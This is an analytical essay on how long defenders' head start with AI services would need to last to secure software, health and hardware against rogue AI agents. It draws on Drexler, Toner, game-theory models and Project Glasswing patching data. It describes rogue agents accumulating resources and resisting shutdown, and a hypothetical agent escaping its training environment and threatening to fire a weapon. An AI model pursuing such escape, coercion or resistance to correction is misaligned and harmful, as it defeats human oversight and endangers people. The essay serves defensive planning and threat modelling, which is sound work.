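# How long a defensive head start would need to last to secure the world against rogue AI agents

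## What is a defensive head start, and what would it have to accomplish?

A defensive head start is the time between when defenders can first use a given AI capability and when hostile agents can use it against them. Some strategies for advanced AI depend on such a head start. Their proponents expect powerful but limited AI systems to arrive first, and want people to use them to secure software, public health and computing hardware before more dangerous systems appear. These strategies work only if defenders can build the defences before the head start ends. No published work gives a single authoritative figure for how long the head start would need to be.

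The limited systems are AI services, which perform bounded tasks on request and pursue no open-ended goals of their own. A translation system may contain a great deal of knowledge about the world, but its work is over once it has returned the translated text. A general agent can pursue goals over many steps and in most fields, and it chooses its own intermediate actions. It is a rogue agent if it does so against the wishes of those responsible for it, or with nobody in control of it. A rogue agent need not be malicious, because a system that persistently pursues any unbounded goal has reason to gather money and computing power and to keep people from switching it off.

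These definitions make the boundary between services and agents look clearer than it is. A service that remembers earlier requests, or works unattended for a day on a long task, has some features of an agent, and engineers can build agents out of services.

### Drexler's prepared world

An early version of the strategy appears in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In Section 32, he claims that superintelligent agents, which are far more capable than humans, would not necessarily be able to take over a world that had prepared for them, even if their goals conflicted with human values.

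Developers already automate parts of AI research. If they continue, Drexler argues, they will eventually have services that can develop further services, and together these could perform almost any task at a superintelligent level before anyone has built a general agent. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can serve more or less any goal, so people could direct these services at defence as readily as at anything else. No hostile agent of comparable ability would yet exist to interfere, and Drexler expects that civilisation could mobilise enormous resources for the job.

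Bostrom warned of AI systems with "superpowers" in fields such as hacking and strategic planning. Drexler points out that Bostrom's definition is relative: an agent has a superpower only if its ability in a field substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An agent that arrives among equally capable systems already working on defence would be formidable but would not have a superpower. The head start is meant to prevent an agent from having such an advantage over the rest of civilisation. Drexler does not assume that the agent is weak or that anyone has learned how to give agents the right goals.

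The preparation has four parts, beginning with design contests in which simulated attackers and defenders explore what attacks are possible and what would block them. Drexler would make the simulated physics favour the attacker and give the defender a very large advantage in quantity, so that any design that holds has a wide margin of safety. He says a thorough search would require a good approximation to "technological completion", Bostrom's term for a state in which civilisation has worked out nearly every important technology that is possible. That is a severe requirement, even though Drexler applies it only to designs.

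Defenders then deploy the defenses they learned to build in the contests, in advance and with more equipment and computing power than they expect to need. Surveillance and security measures follow and continue indefinitely. Surveillance has to establish a reliable upper bound on the physical capabilities of every actor who might be untrustworthy, and defenders use that knowledge to design security measures that forestall threats. Drexler concedes that crude measures might require strong interventions or tight constraints on the physical resources people may hold, but he presumes that well-designed ones could be milder.

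He describes all this as "only an abstract sketch of a development process and objective", sets aside the politics of getting there, and gives no duration for any part of it. The four parts would surely run at different speeds. Design contests run on computers and might go quickly once the services exist. Deployment needs factories, installers and the consent of whoever owns the equipment. Surveillance and security measures are ongoing, so the relevant duration is the time they take to become fully operational.

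### Who would have the lead?

Unopposed preparation is possible only if somebody has the services before anybody has a dangerous agent. In effect, the argument assumes that relatively responsible organisations will develop comprehensive services well before anyone else develops equally powerful AI. This assumption is among the argument's weakest parts, though it is plausible if advanced AI needs hardware that only large companies can afford. Such companies tend to avoid large risks, and if services were already bringing them rapid progress, moderate concern about safety might be enough to deter them from building something more dangerous. A poorly funded start-up has more reason to take such risks. Drexler himself raises the possibility, in a separate section on computing power, that machines performing a thousand trillion operations a second could exceed the basic functional capacity of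 the human brain. If they do, many organisations could obtain the necessary hardware.

Drexler acknowledges that the AI services in his model could also make dangerous agents easier to develop and empower bad actors. The same services that open the head start could therefore shorten it. In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, a retrospective on the 2019 report, he wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably.

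Drexler's later essays partly answer the objection. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, from December 2024, he argues that no competitor in an AI race can be confident of winning, because none can predict the pace of advances, the weapons its rivals might develop or the outcome of a war between AI-equipped forces. He expects this uncertainty to push rivals towards deploying defences together and verifying each other's actions. The head start would then be shared rather than held by a single responsible leader. His argument also does not require defensive technology to be better than offensive technology, since cooperating defenders could deploy on a far larger scale.

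On this account, the turn to cooperation could come late, as long as analysts have already prepared the plans. Drexler relies on AI to expand what he calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, produce and deploy complex systems quickly and at scale. He makes the same case in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of two years of essays. He comes closest to giving a duration in a footnote to the 2024 essay, where he writes that AI-driven changes in force postures, the way states equip and position their armed forces, might credibly take years rather than decades, and that realistic scenarios might compress them into months. He shows no calculation behind this, and a prepared world would have to change more than its armed forces.

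His reply works better for great powers than for everyone else. Governments can negotiate and inspect one another, but a small developer that carelessly releases an agent is not part of their agreement. Waiting until late also makes sense only if AI can shorten the slow stages of the work. If a stage depends on construction or legislation that AI barely speeds up, having a plan ready saves little more than the planning time.

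### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy specialist Helen Toner describes a related idea for human misuse, the adaptation buffer. This is the time between a capability's appearance in frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, and its wide availability. Frontier models cost more and more to train, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls steeply once somebody has reached it. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

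Toner concludes from this that a government can monitor the frontier by concentrating on the few developers with the largest clusters. But to stop a particular ability from spreading, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, it would have to restrict ever more people and machines as the cost falls. Toner thinks that effort would become invasive and then fail. She would use the interval to build defences, many of which involve no AI, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and training for the operators of critical infrastructure.

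Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that developers with the largest computing budgets are likely to encounter dangerous capabilities first. Those capabilities spread as training becomes more efficient, but by then those developers may have stronger models with which to create defensive tools. Toner accepts that a newer model can, to some extent and in some cases, defend against attacks by an older one.

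The idea has since entered practice in cybersecurity. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, giving its model Mythos to a small group of organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. This is an example of managed access, in which a developer gives a capable model to selected defenders before, or instead of, the general public. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) says that managed access gives defenders a head start, but that the extra time is of little use unless somebody decides which defenders to help first, turns the model into tools they can operate, and distributes those tools.

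Toner proposes the buffer as a response to misuse by people and says explicitly that it does not address AI takeover. Societies have long dealt with new technologies that strengthen criminals and terrorists, and have usually adapted over time. But they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would help there. Even for misuse, she has doubts about adaptation if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. The buffer is a useful model of a defensive head start, but its success against human attackers would be weak evidence that it would work against rogue agents.

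### A test for whether the time is enough

Let L be the length of the defensive head start. Let T be the required time for one defence, meaning the time needed to bring it from its present state to the level judged sufficient. Some defences are indispensable, in the sense that an attacker who gets past that one defence could cause the catastrophe whatever the state of the others. If there are *n* of these, the head start is long enough only when

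L ≥ the largest of T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ.

Each T is the sum of the time taken by stages that must happen in sequence. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a general cycle that suggests what these stages are: people identify and assess a risk, identify and assess possible responses, then implement the responses and measure whether they work. The last stage can take up most of T. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

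A small example shows how the test behaves. The numbers in it are inventions and estimate nothing.

| Defence | Successive stages, in months (invented) | T |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | find flaws 1; write and test repairs 3; install them 8 | 12 |
| Pathogen warning system | obtain funds and sites 6; build 14; trial 4 | 24 |
| Register of AI chips | pass a law 9; count the chips 6 | 15 |

Suppose that the head start, L, is 18 months. Software repair and the chip register finish in time, but the warning system takes 24 months, so the world is not ready when the head start ends. An AI tool that found every software flaw in a day would cut T for software repair to about 11 months, but the warning system would still be six months late. Cutting the construction of the warning system from 14 months to 8 would reduce its T to 18 months, which is just soon enough. Lengthening the head start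 by six months would also be enough.

The three programmes run side by side, so completing them all would take less than the 51-month sum of their times, although they would begin to delay one another if they needed the same engineers or budget. Where two defences can substitute for each other, only the quicker one matters. Uncertainty makes the test harder to pass than the table implies. If each programme had an independent 80 per cent chance of finishing in time, the chance that all three would do so would be only about 51 per cent.

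T also depends on a judgement about what level of defense is sufficient. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes one standard, under societal readiness, that the resources and abilities needed to cause severe harm should stay relatively high even when attackers have AI assistance, but it does not quantify "relatively high". AI developers' safety frameworks are little help because they typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An estimate of T has to state the level it assumes, because the last few installations may take longer than all the earlier ones together.

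### When the clock starts and stops

Analysts disagree about when L starts and when it ends. A capability may first exist inside a company, where only staff can use it. Outside defenders may get access some months later, and may need more months to build tools that work in a hospital or a water utility. Suppose the 18 months in the example start when the capability first exists, and outside defenders wait four months for access. They then have 14 months, which is too short for either the chip register or the warning system.

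Work on defences can also start before the capability exists. Toner recommends lengthening the buffer through better forecasting and a limited delay in wide availability, and she would start on defences as soon as a dangerous capability is clearly coming. Under the definition of L used here, this early work shortens T instead of lengthening L, because the defence is further along when defenders get the capability. Either way of counting is sound, as long as the same months aren't both added to L and subtracted from T.

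At the other end, wide availability is a late and generous point at which to stop the clock. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of open-weight models, and Ee and Kraprayoon put the past lag of these models behind the frontier at about eight months. A single hostile actor might not have to wait for an open-weight release. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), defenders' time is preserved while attackers do not know that a capability exists, or while they know of it but have no system that possesses it. A leak or a public demonstration ends the first condition. Theft of the model, an untrustworthy employee, a premature open release or, eventually, another developer's equivalent model can end the second. If a thief obtained the model in month ten of the example, all three defences would be unfinished. An analyst who stopped the clock at the first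 successful attack would get a longer L, because attackers also need time to turn a model into a working operation.

With rogue agents, the gap can disappear. A human attacker has to obtain the model from somebody, and the adaptation buffer measures how long that takes. A rogue agent may be the frontier model itself, running on its developer's own computers. It then has the capability as soon as the developer does. Defenders have a head start in that case only if services with the same capability were available earlier, or if the developer can keep the agent contained while defenders work. Measuring how far the leading company is ahead of its followers does not reveal the length of either interval.

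## How much of the world must be defended?

Defenders can finish sooner if the defence still works with gaps in it. For example, if one good vaccine will protect everyone, it doesn't matter if other laboratories fail to produce one. Defenders have more to do if a single stolen password opens everything, because nearly every password holder then has to be careful before the head start ends. An estimate of the required time therefore has to account for how separate protections combine.

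### The weakest part, the best part or the total

Economists traditionally assumed that people's contributions to a shared good simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that they can also combine in other ways. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the protection that each of n people or organisations provides. The protection that everybody receives, X, may be:

- the sum, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, so that the total decides;
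- the smallest contribution, X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), so that the weakest part decides;
- the largest contribution, X = max(x₁, …, xₙ), so that the best part decides.

Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, illustrate these rules with a medieval city. If each family guards one stretch of the wall during a siege, the city's safety depends on the laziest family. It depends on the best knight if champions settle the dispute by single combat, and on everyone's combined efforts in a war of attrition. More than one rule can apply to the same software company. One careless programmer can introduce a security flaw, whereas the work of testers adds up, so Anderson and Moore suggest hiring more testers and fewer but more competent programmers.

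The weakest-part rule applies when any employee's login opens the same files, because an attacker needs to steal only one login. Inventing a vaccine follows the best-part rule, because one success is enough no matter how many other attempts fail. Distributing the vaccine doesn't follow this rule, because a country that receives no doses doesn't benefit from the invention.

Disease control is harder to classify. Each infection that a health service prevents lowers the chance that others are infected, so efforts in many places add up even if a few places do little, which fits the total rule. Eradication follows the weakest-part rule. *Developing Eradication Investment Cases for Onchocerciasis, Lymphatic Filariasis, and Human African Trypanosomiasis* notes that one country's failure to eliminate a disease is enough to prevent its eradication. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*,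 apply the same rule to ordinary control, because an outbreak in any country puts the others at risk. This seems too strong as a description of the harm. A country that controls the disease badly does endanger its neighbours, but those with good testing and isolation will usually still have fewer cases than those without.

How individual efforts combine to produce a shared good also affects how hard people try. Hirshleifer found that people neglect a shared good less when it depends on the weakest contribution than when it depends on the total, and more when it depends on the best contribution. A family has a reason to maintain its stretch of a shared wall because a gap would endanger the family too. If one knight is enough to defend everyone, each knight can stay at home and hope that another will fight.

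Experiments give less reason for optimism about the weakest-part rule. In a game that Caparrós and Finus describe, each player picks a number from 1 to 7, and the payoff depends on that number and the lowest number anyone in the group picks. Everyone gets 130 if they all pick 7, but a player who picks 7 gets only 10 if somebody else picks 1. Picking 1 guarantees 70. Over repeated rounds, the average choice fell below 2 and the lowest choice approached 1, although every player would have been better off if they had all picked 7. Groups did reach the best outcome in another experiment, in which players could exclude others from the group. Some companies can do the same by disconnecting an insecure supplier, but exclusion is much less useful against a pathogen.

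Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that, under the weakest-part rule, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable the system is. The system becomes less reliable as more participants with differing costs join. Under the total rule, more participants make it more reliable, at least when someone coordinates their efforts. A worldwide defence has a very large number of participants, so its reliability depends heavily on which rule applies.

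### A thousand targets and five steps

Suppose that a rogue agent can achieve its aim by breaking into any one of 1,000 targets, that each target falls with probability 1 per cent, and that the outcomes are independent. All the targets hold with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so the attacker succeeds with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996 per cent.

Partial progress helps little. If defenders made 500 of the targets perfectly secure, the attacker would still succeed with probability 99.3 per cent. With 900 secure, the figure would be 63 per cent. If defenders instead improved all 1,000 at once, they would have to cut the risk at each target from 1 per cent to about 0.005 per cent to bring the overall risk down to 5 per cent. For a defence of this kind, the head start must last about as long as the slowest owner takes.

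The arithmetic favours defenders when the attacker has to complete a sequence. Suppose that an attack needs five steps and each succeeds with probability 80 per cent, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The whole attack then succeeds with probability

0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent.

If an attack has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, defenders who halve the chance at any one step also halve the chance that the whole attack succeeds, to about 16 per cent. Halving the chance at all five steps would bring it down to about 1 per cent.

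This result depends on the attacker having only one attempt and no way round the guarded step. If the agent could make ten independent attempts, the probability of at least one success would be 98 per cent before the improvement and 83 per cent after it. If it could replace the guarded step with another method that works 80 per cent of the time, the improvement would achieve nothing. Defenders therefore gain most from guarding a step that every plausible route requires, and from making a failed attempt so damaging to the attacker, or so visible, that it cannot simply try again.

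All the percentages in these cases are invented. Nobody knows how many targets would be enough to cause a real catastrophe, or how likely each is to fall.

### When failures are not independent

Independence is the least realistic assumption in both calculations. Thousands of organisations use the same operating systems, cloud providers and security products. Anderson and Moore report that this worries insurers, who can cover scattered losses more easily than losses from a worm or virus that hits all their customers at once.

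Ee and Kraprayoon give two examples of shared software causing widespread trouble. Attackers slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI agent frameworks depend on, to collect credentials from anyone who installed it. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted many airports, though no attacker was involved.

To see how shared software changes the numbers, now suppose the extreme case, in which all 1,000 targets run the same program and the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw that opens every copy.

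| Outcome | Independent targets | One shared program |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 target falls | 99.996% | 1% |
| At least 20 targets fall | about 0.3% | 1% |
| All 1,000 fall | practically 0% | 1% |
| Average number that fall | 10 | 10 |

Making systems identical doesn't change the average loss, but it makes losing at least one far less likely and losing all of them far more likely. If one breach is enough for a catastrophe, the world is safer with identical, well-guarded systems. Varied systems are safer if civilisation can absorb a few breaches and the danger lies in many at once, because an attacker must breach each one separately.

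The table also suggests a way to reduce the work. Defenders may be unable to stop every break-in, but they can often limit the damage from each one, for example by separating networks and keeping equipment that staff can run by hand. If a catastrophe then requires 20 independent failures instead of one, its probability falls from near certainty to about 0.3 per cent, even if no target becomes harder to enter. This holds only if the failures really are independent, and twenty separated networks that all depend on one remote-access product might still fail together.

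Correlated failures also weaken the five-step defence. The skill that gets an agent past the first safeguard may also get it past the rest. In the extreme case, there is an 80 per cent chance that the agent is good enough to pass every step, and otherwise it passes none. The attack then succeeds with probability 80 per cent rather than 33 per cent, and the other four safeguards add nothing. Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to fail together. For example, if a laboratory checks a customer's identity by telephone and also screens the order, an agent would need to deceive it in two different ways.

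### What to protect first

Defenders cannot do everything during a short head start, so they need to set priorities. Writing about cybersecurity in June 2026, Ee and Kraprayoon suggested two ways to do this. Defenders could first give better tools to cloud companies and security providers that already serve many customers, or they could start with the organisations whose failure would do the most damage.

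On consequences, they consider the usual American definition of critical infrastructure too broad to be useful, since it includes shopping malls. Among civilian systems, they prioritize lifeline services such as energy, water, transport and communications, whose loss causes immediate and widespread harm. Their first military priority is the systems for commanding nuclear weapons, and they note that armed forces also depend on civilian facilities such as ports.

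They would then consider how long each service takes to recover. A power grid with good fail-safes might be running again within hours, but a damaged bridge, railway line or water plant could take days to repair. Two services with the same number of customers can therefore deserve different priorities. Recovery time probably matters even more against a rogue agent that attacks repeatedly, because the damage from one attack may not be repaired before the next.

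All these services rely on some of the same software and equipment. Besides open-source packages, Ee and Kraprayoon point to the devices that connect an organisation's network to the outside world. They cite the security company Mandiant's finding that the four vulnerabilities attackers exploited most often in 2024 were all in such devices. The hacking group Volt Typhoon used flaws in Fortinet, Ivanti and Cisco products to enter many critical networks. Defensive AI tools could become another shared weakness if many organisations install the same ones. Ee and Kraprayoon put hardware later in their order because hardware flaws are rare, but they would still warn defenders about these flaws early because the affected chips can stay in use for decades.

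Fixing shared components first makes sense under every rule, because one repair can protect many users once they install it. Ranking targets by consequences works well where the outcome depends on total losses, because defenders prevent the largest losses first. But where an attacker needs only one target, the ranking only determines where defenders start, and they still have to secure every target on it.

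Progress is likely to be slowest at the end of the list. Many hospitals, utilities and port authorities have old systems and small security budgets, and can tolerate few interruptions. They compete for specialists with banks that pay more, and Ee and Kraprayoon warn that training skilled staff could take years even if these organisations raised salaries. Security companies have little commercial reason to build products for such a small and fragmented market. Until now these organisations have survived partly because skilled human attackers were scarce and had better targets, a protection that cheap AI attackers would remove.

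A hospital with access to a powerful model still needs people who can supervise it, fit it into existing equipment and tell when its output is wrong. Ee and Kraprayoon propose sending engineers to work inside these organisations, as the software company Palantir does with its military and intelligence customers. They also describe UPGRADE, an American government programme spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems. One of its teams is building simulated hospitals to test the tools safely. This kind of help could shorten the wait for trained staff, but somebody still has to visit or connect each of a great many sites.

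In Varian's terms, hospitals and utilities are likely to have a low ratio of private benefit to cost, because they pay for the protection while much of the benefit goes to other people. A subsidy or an outside team raises that ratio, but advice does not.

### Byrnes's case against relying on good AI

The discussion so far has assumed that defenders with capable AI would be free to use it. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes doubts that this would be enough. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that good artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from bad ones. An AGI is a system with broad abilities comparable to or greater than a person's.

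Part of his case is that destroying something is often easier than protecting it. An attacker needs to release a pathogen successfully only once, whereas the people responding have to detect it, develop treatments and get them to whole populations. Good AI can help with the response, but responding can still be harder than attacking even when both sides are equally intelligent.

Byrnes also expects that people won't trust the good AGIs enough. Stopping a hostile agent might require controlling other people's computers or making decisions faster than any person could review them. A developer that isn't certain its own system is safe has good reason to refuse it these powers. Many precautions that prevent a defensive system from going wrong, such as human approval for each action, also slow it down. Byrnes argues that good AGIs may also lack the resources the task requires.

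otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post written partly with AI assistance, develop a related point about law. A defensive AI that follows its operators' wishes has to stay within the law, because the operators are liable for what it does. A hostile agent can spread to any server it manages to hack, manipulate people and hire helpers with stolen money. A private security company has few legal powers outside its clients' own systems. Police have more, but can act only after somebody has broken a law, and only on their own territory. Armed forces can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war. Governments could write more permissive rules for defensive AI, although otto.barten and Martin warn that such rules might themselves threaten citizens.

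These arguments affect some kinds of preparation much more than others. A company needs no special authority to repair its own software, and a city can buy protective equipment under ordinary law. The legal problem is most severe when defenders want to search other people's machines for hostile agents or shut down another developer's system. Drexler's prepared world includes lasting surveillance of that kind. His use of bounded services, which may be easier to trust than agents, answers only part of the objection, because somebody must still authorise the surveillance.

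No head start is long enough if a defence needs an authority that the public will never grant. More time does help if the obstacle is inexperience, because operators can begin with closely supervised tools and give them more freedom as they prove reliable.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. He considers more extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction, or building an enormous defence system after an AI catastrophe has changed people's minds. He thinks people are unlikely to carry out these measures, and fears that doing so imperfectly would be disastrous.

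### Could larger resources make up for it?

One reply is that a rogue agent would face the rest of the world. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay arguing against AI doom, says that a single AI agent would have to be better than the vast majority of people and other AI agents to gain control, and considers this extremely unlikely because specialists outperform generalists. Drexler's relative definition of superpowers rests on a similar idea. otto.barten and Martin acknowledge that law-abiding defenders can draw on money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of authorities, which a fugitive agent may lack.

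A result from game theory gives some idea of how large the advantage in resources would have to be. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) discusses contests in which two sides divide their budgets among several targets. Let the defender have a budget of D and the attacker a budget of A. If there are n equally exposed targets and the defender must hold all of them, the defender's chance of success in equilibrium, when both sides play as well as they can, is

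D / (2nA) when D is less than nA, and 1 − nA / (2D) otherwise.

A defender that must protect n targets does as well as it would protecting one target against an attacker with n times the money. With 1,000 targets, a defender with ten times the attacker's budget succeeds only 0.5 per cent of the time. It needs 1,000 times the attacker's budget for an even chance of success and 5,000 times for a 90 per cent chance.

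Defenders may be able to match that ratio early on. Against an agent with $10 million to spend, a 5,000-fold advantage would cost $50 billion, which large governments could afford. Against an agent with $10 billion, it would cost $50 trillion. The argument that defenders have more resources is therefore much stronger while the agent is poor, and it weakens if the agent can accumulate money and computing power. It also assumes that the defenders' own AI systems stay on the defenders' side.

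The formula assumes that every target is equally exposed, which is true of few real networks. It also takes the budgets as given, although people may not spend what they have. Varian's model of an attacker and a defender instead bases their effort on what it costs each side relative to what that side stands to gain or lose. If this ratio is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If it is lower for the attacker, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. Humanity has an enormous amount to lose, but a water company setting its security budget considers mainly its own losses.

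### Could blocking one necessary step be enough?

The other reply is that defenders need not match the attacker everywhere if a takeover requires a long sequence of successes. The contest formula supports this when the roles are reversed, so that the attacker must win at all five steps and the defender at only one. With equal budgets, the attacker's chance is 1 / (2 × 5), or 10 per cent. The attacker would need five times the defender's budget for an even chance.

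Defenders get this advantage only if they have correctly identified a sequence that the agent cannot avoid. But otto.barten and Martin object that victory in a single domain may be enough for a takeover, and that the sequence within it may be short. In their hypothetical example, an agent escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire it again. Blocking every route through biology would not stop this agent. Defenders would need to block at least one step in each domain, or a step that several domains share, such as the escape.

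When one safeguard is enough, each organisation may leave the blocking to another. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) gives a simple model of this problem with two players. Each player chooses x, the probability that its own safeguard works. The safeguards are independent, and the system is secure if at least one of them works. Each player gains V if the system is secure and loses cx²/2 by providing its safeguard.

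If each organisation expects the other to contribute, both choose x = V/(V + c). When V is half of c, x is one third, and the system is secure with probability 1 − (2/3)², or about 56 per cent. If each instead plans for the other to do nothing, both choose x = V/c, which is one half, and the probability rises to 75 per cent. A government relying on a blocked step would therefore do well to make one organisation clearly responsible for it, or to require each to prepare as though the others might fail.

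More capable agents are also more likely to find a route that nobody thought to block. In a comment on otto.barten and Martin's post, Seth Herd writes that such defences apply to AGI but not really to systems that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. He calls them a stopgap that provides "months to years of improved safety", but gives no calculation. If he is right, blocking a step could lengthen the head start, but defenders would still have to finish the slower work before it ended.

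## How long does it take to fix the world's software?

Software is the best measured of the defences that a head start would have to cover. Fixing a flaw takes five stages: someone discovers it, someone confirms that it is real, the developers write a repair, they release it, and everyone who runs the software installs it. AI has made discovery very fast, but the other stages still depend heavily on how quickly people can work.

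### From discovery to release

Mythos, the Anthropic model behind Project Glasswing, found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The model also wrote a program to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). An attacker could have used the program to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and then host a fake bank site that looked legitimate. The developers fixed the flaw before Anthropic described it publicly, but Anthropic still withheld the technical details because many users would not yet have updated.

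AI models can now find some software flaws in minutes. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, took twenty minutes to find a flaw in part of the Firefox browser. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

Confirming a flaw is slower. WolfSSL is open-source, so anyone can read and reuse its code, and volunteers maintain much software of this kind. In a full review, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses how serious it is, checks that nobody has already fixed it and writes a detailed report for the maintainers. Much of the delay comes from waiting for an available reviewer. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had sent most of its reports (3,225 of 5,087) to maintainers without this independent review, sometimes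 at their request, and the maintainers then had to confirm the flaws themselves.

Anthropic reported in May that developers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos. The true average is probably longer. Developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and if Anthropic averaged over those 75, it left out the flaws that were still unpatched, including those that will take longest to fix.

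Whoever finds a flaw normally gives the software's developers a deadline to fix it, then publishes the details. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* set this deadline at 90 days, the industry standard. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for newly reported serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Anthropic says it is making the change because other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. Google's Project Zero team will cut its own deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. But a shorter deadline doesn't give developers more staff, and in November Anthropic was allowing an extra 30 days for serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit.

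A finished repair may then wait for the next release. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that comes with both Windows and macOS, released one version this summer 70 days after the previous one. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that they brought the following release forward by a few weeks because of one serious flaw. Fixes for 21 lesser flaws had also been waiting for that release.

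### How quickly do owners install the fixes?

Installation is the stage with the most data. According to CyberScoop, the telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025 and found that they took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 days the year before. Verizon looked at flaws in the US government's catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit, which ought to be the first that owners fix. Even so, the organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of them, down from 38 per cent. The median presumably covers only completed repairs, so it would not show how long the other 74 per cent will take.

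Much of the evidence comes from Qualys, which sells tools for managing software flaws and so has a commercial interest in the subject. It contributed more than a billion anonymised repair records over four years of Verizon's reports, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). Few other organisations could supply records on that scale.

By these figures, fixing a confirmed flaw takes roughly three months in an ordinary case where nothing goes wrong. That assumes two weeks to make the repair, a wait of half a 70-day release cycle, and the median 43 days to install it, for a total of 14 + 35 + 43 = 92 days. Many owners would still not have installed the repair by then.

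Attackers often exploit flaws before defenders can patch them. In 2018, the average time between a patch's release and the first known exploitation of the flaw was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024 it had fallen to −1 day. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts it at an estimated −7 days for 2025, so exploitation began on average a week before the patch was released.

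The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. It also combines attackers who know about a flaw before the developers do with attackers who learn about it from the patch. Installing patches faster helps only against the second group, which now has less work to do. The Atlantic Council describes a test in which Mythos turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, at about $2,000 each.

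A defensive head start is hard to preserve while patches are being installed. While only defenders have the model, they can find and repair flaws in private, but distributing a patch to millions of users also shows attackers where the flaw was.

### Project Glasswing as a trial

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, is the closest thing so far to a trial of a defensive head start. Its partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). It had about 50 partners by late May. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic then added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

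Partners searched their own software and within a month had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source projects, more than 1,000 of them by May, and reported the flaws it found to the projects' maintainers. Nearly all the public counts come from the open-source search.

Anthropic publishes these counts on a dashboard and keeps a public ledger listing each flaw it has reported or plans to report.

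| Open-source flaws | 22 May | September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, according to the dashboard text quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Developers had patched about 6 per cent of them. The programme was young and most of the 90-day deadlines had not expired, so some delay was to be expected. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they had no capacity left, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

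The security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic argued that publishing details too early would endanger users. Its ledger offers a partial remedy, because each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the finding that outsiders can check against the details once Anthropic publishes them. Until then, outsiders cannot judge how important the flaw is.

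In October Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It had found more than 29,000 candidates and manually reviewed only about 6,000. On 2 November the dashboard listed 6,376 candidates that outside firms had reviewed, which left 31,590. At the same pace, the firms would need about three more years to review the rest if they did all their reviewing in the seven months after the launch, or about five if they spread it over the full year that the dashboard covers.

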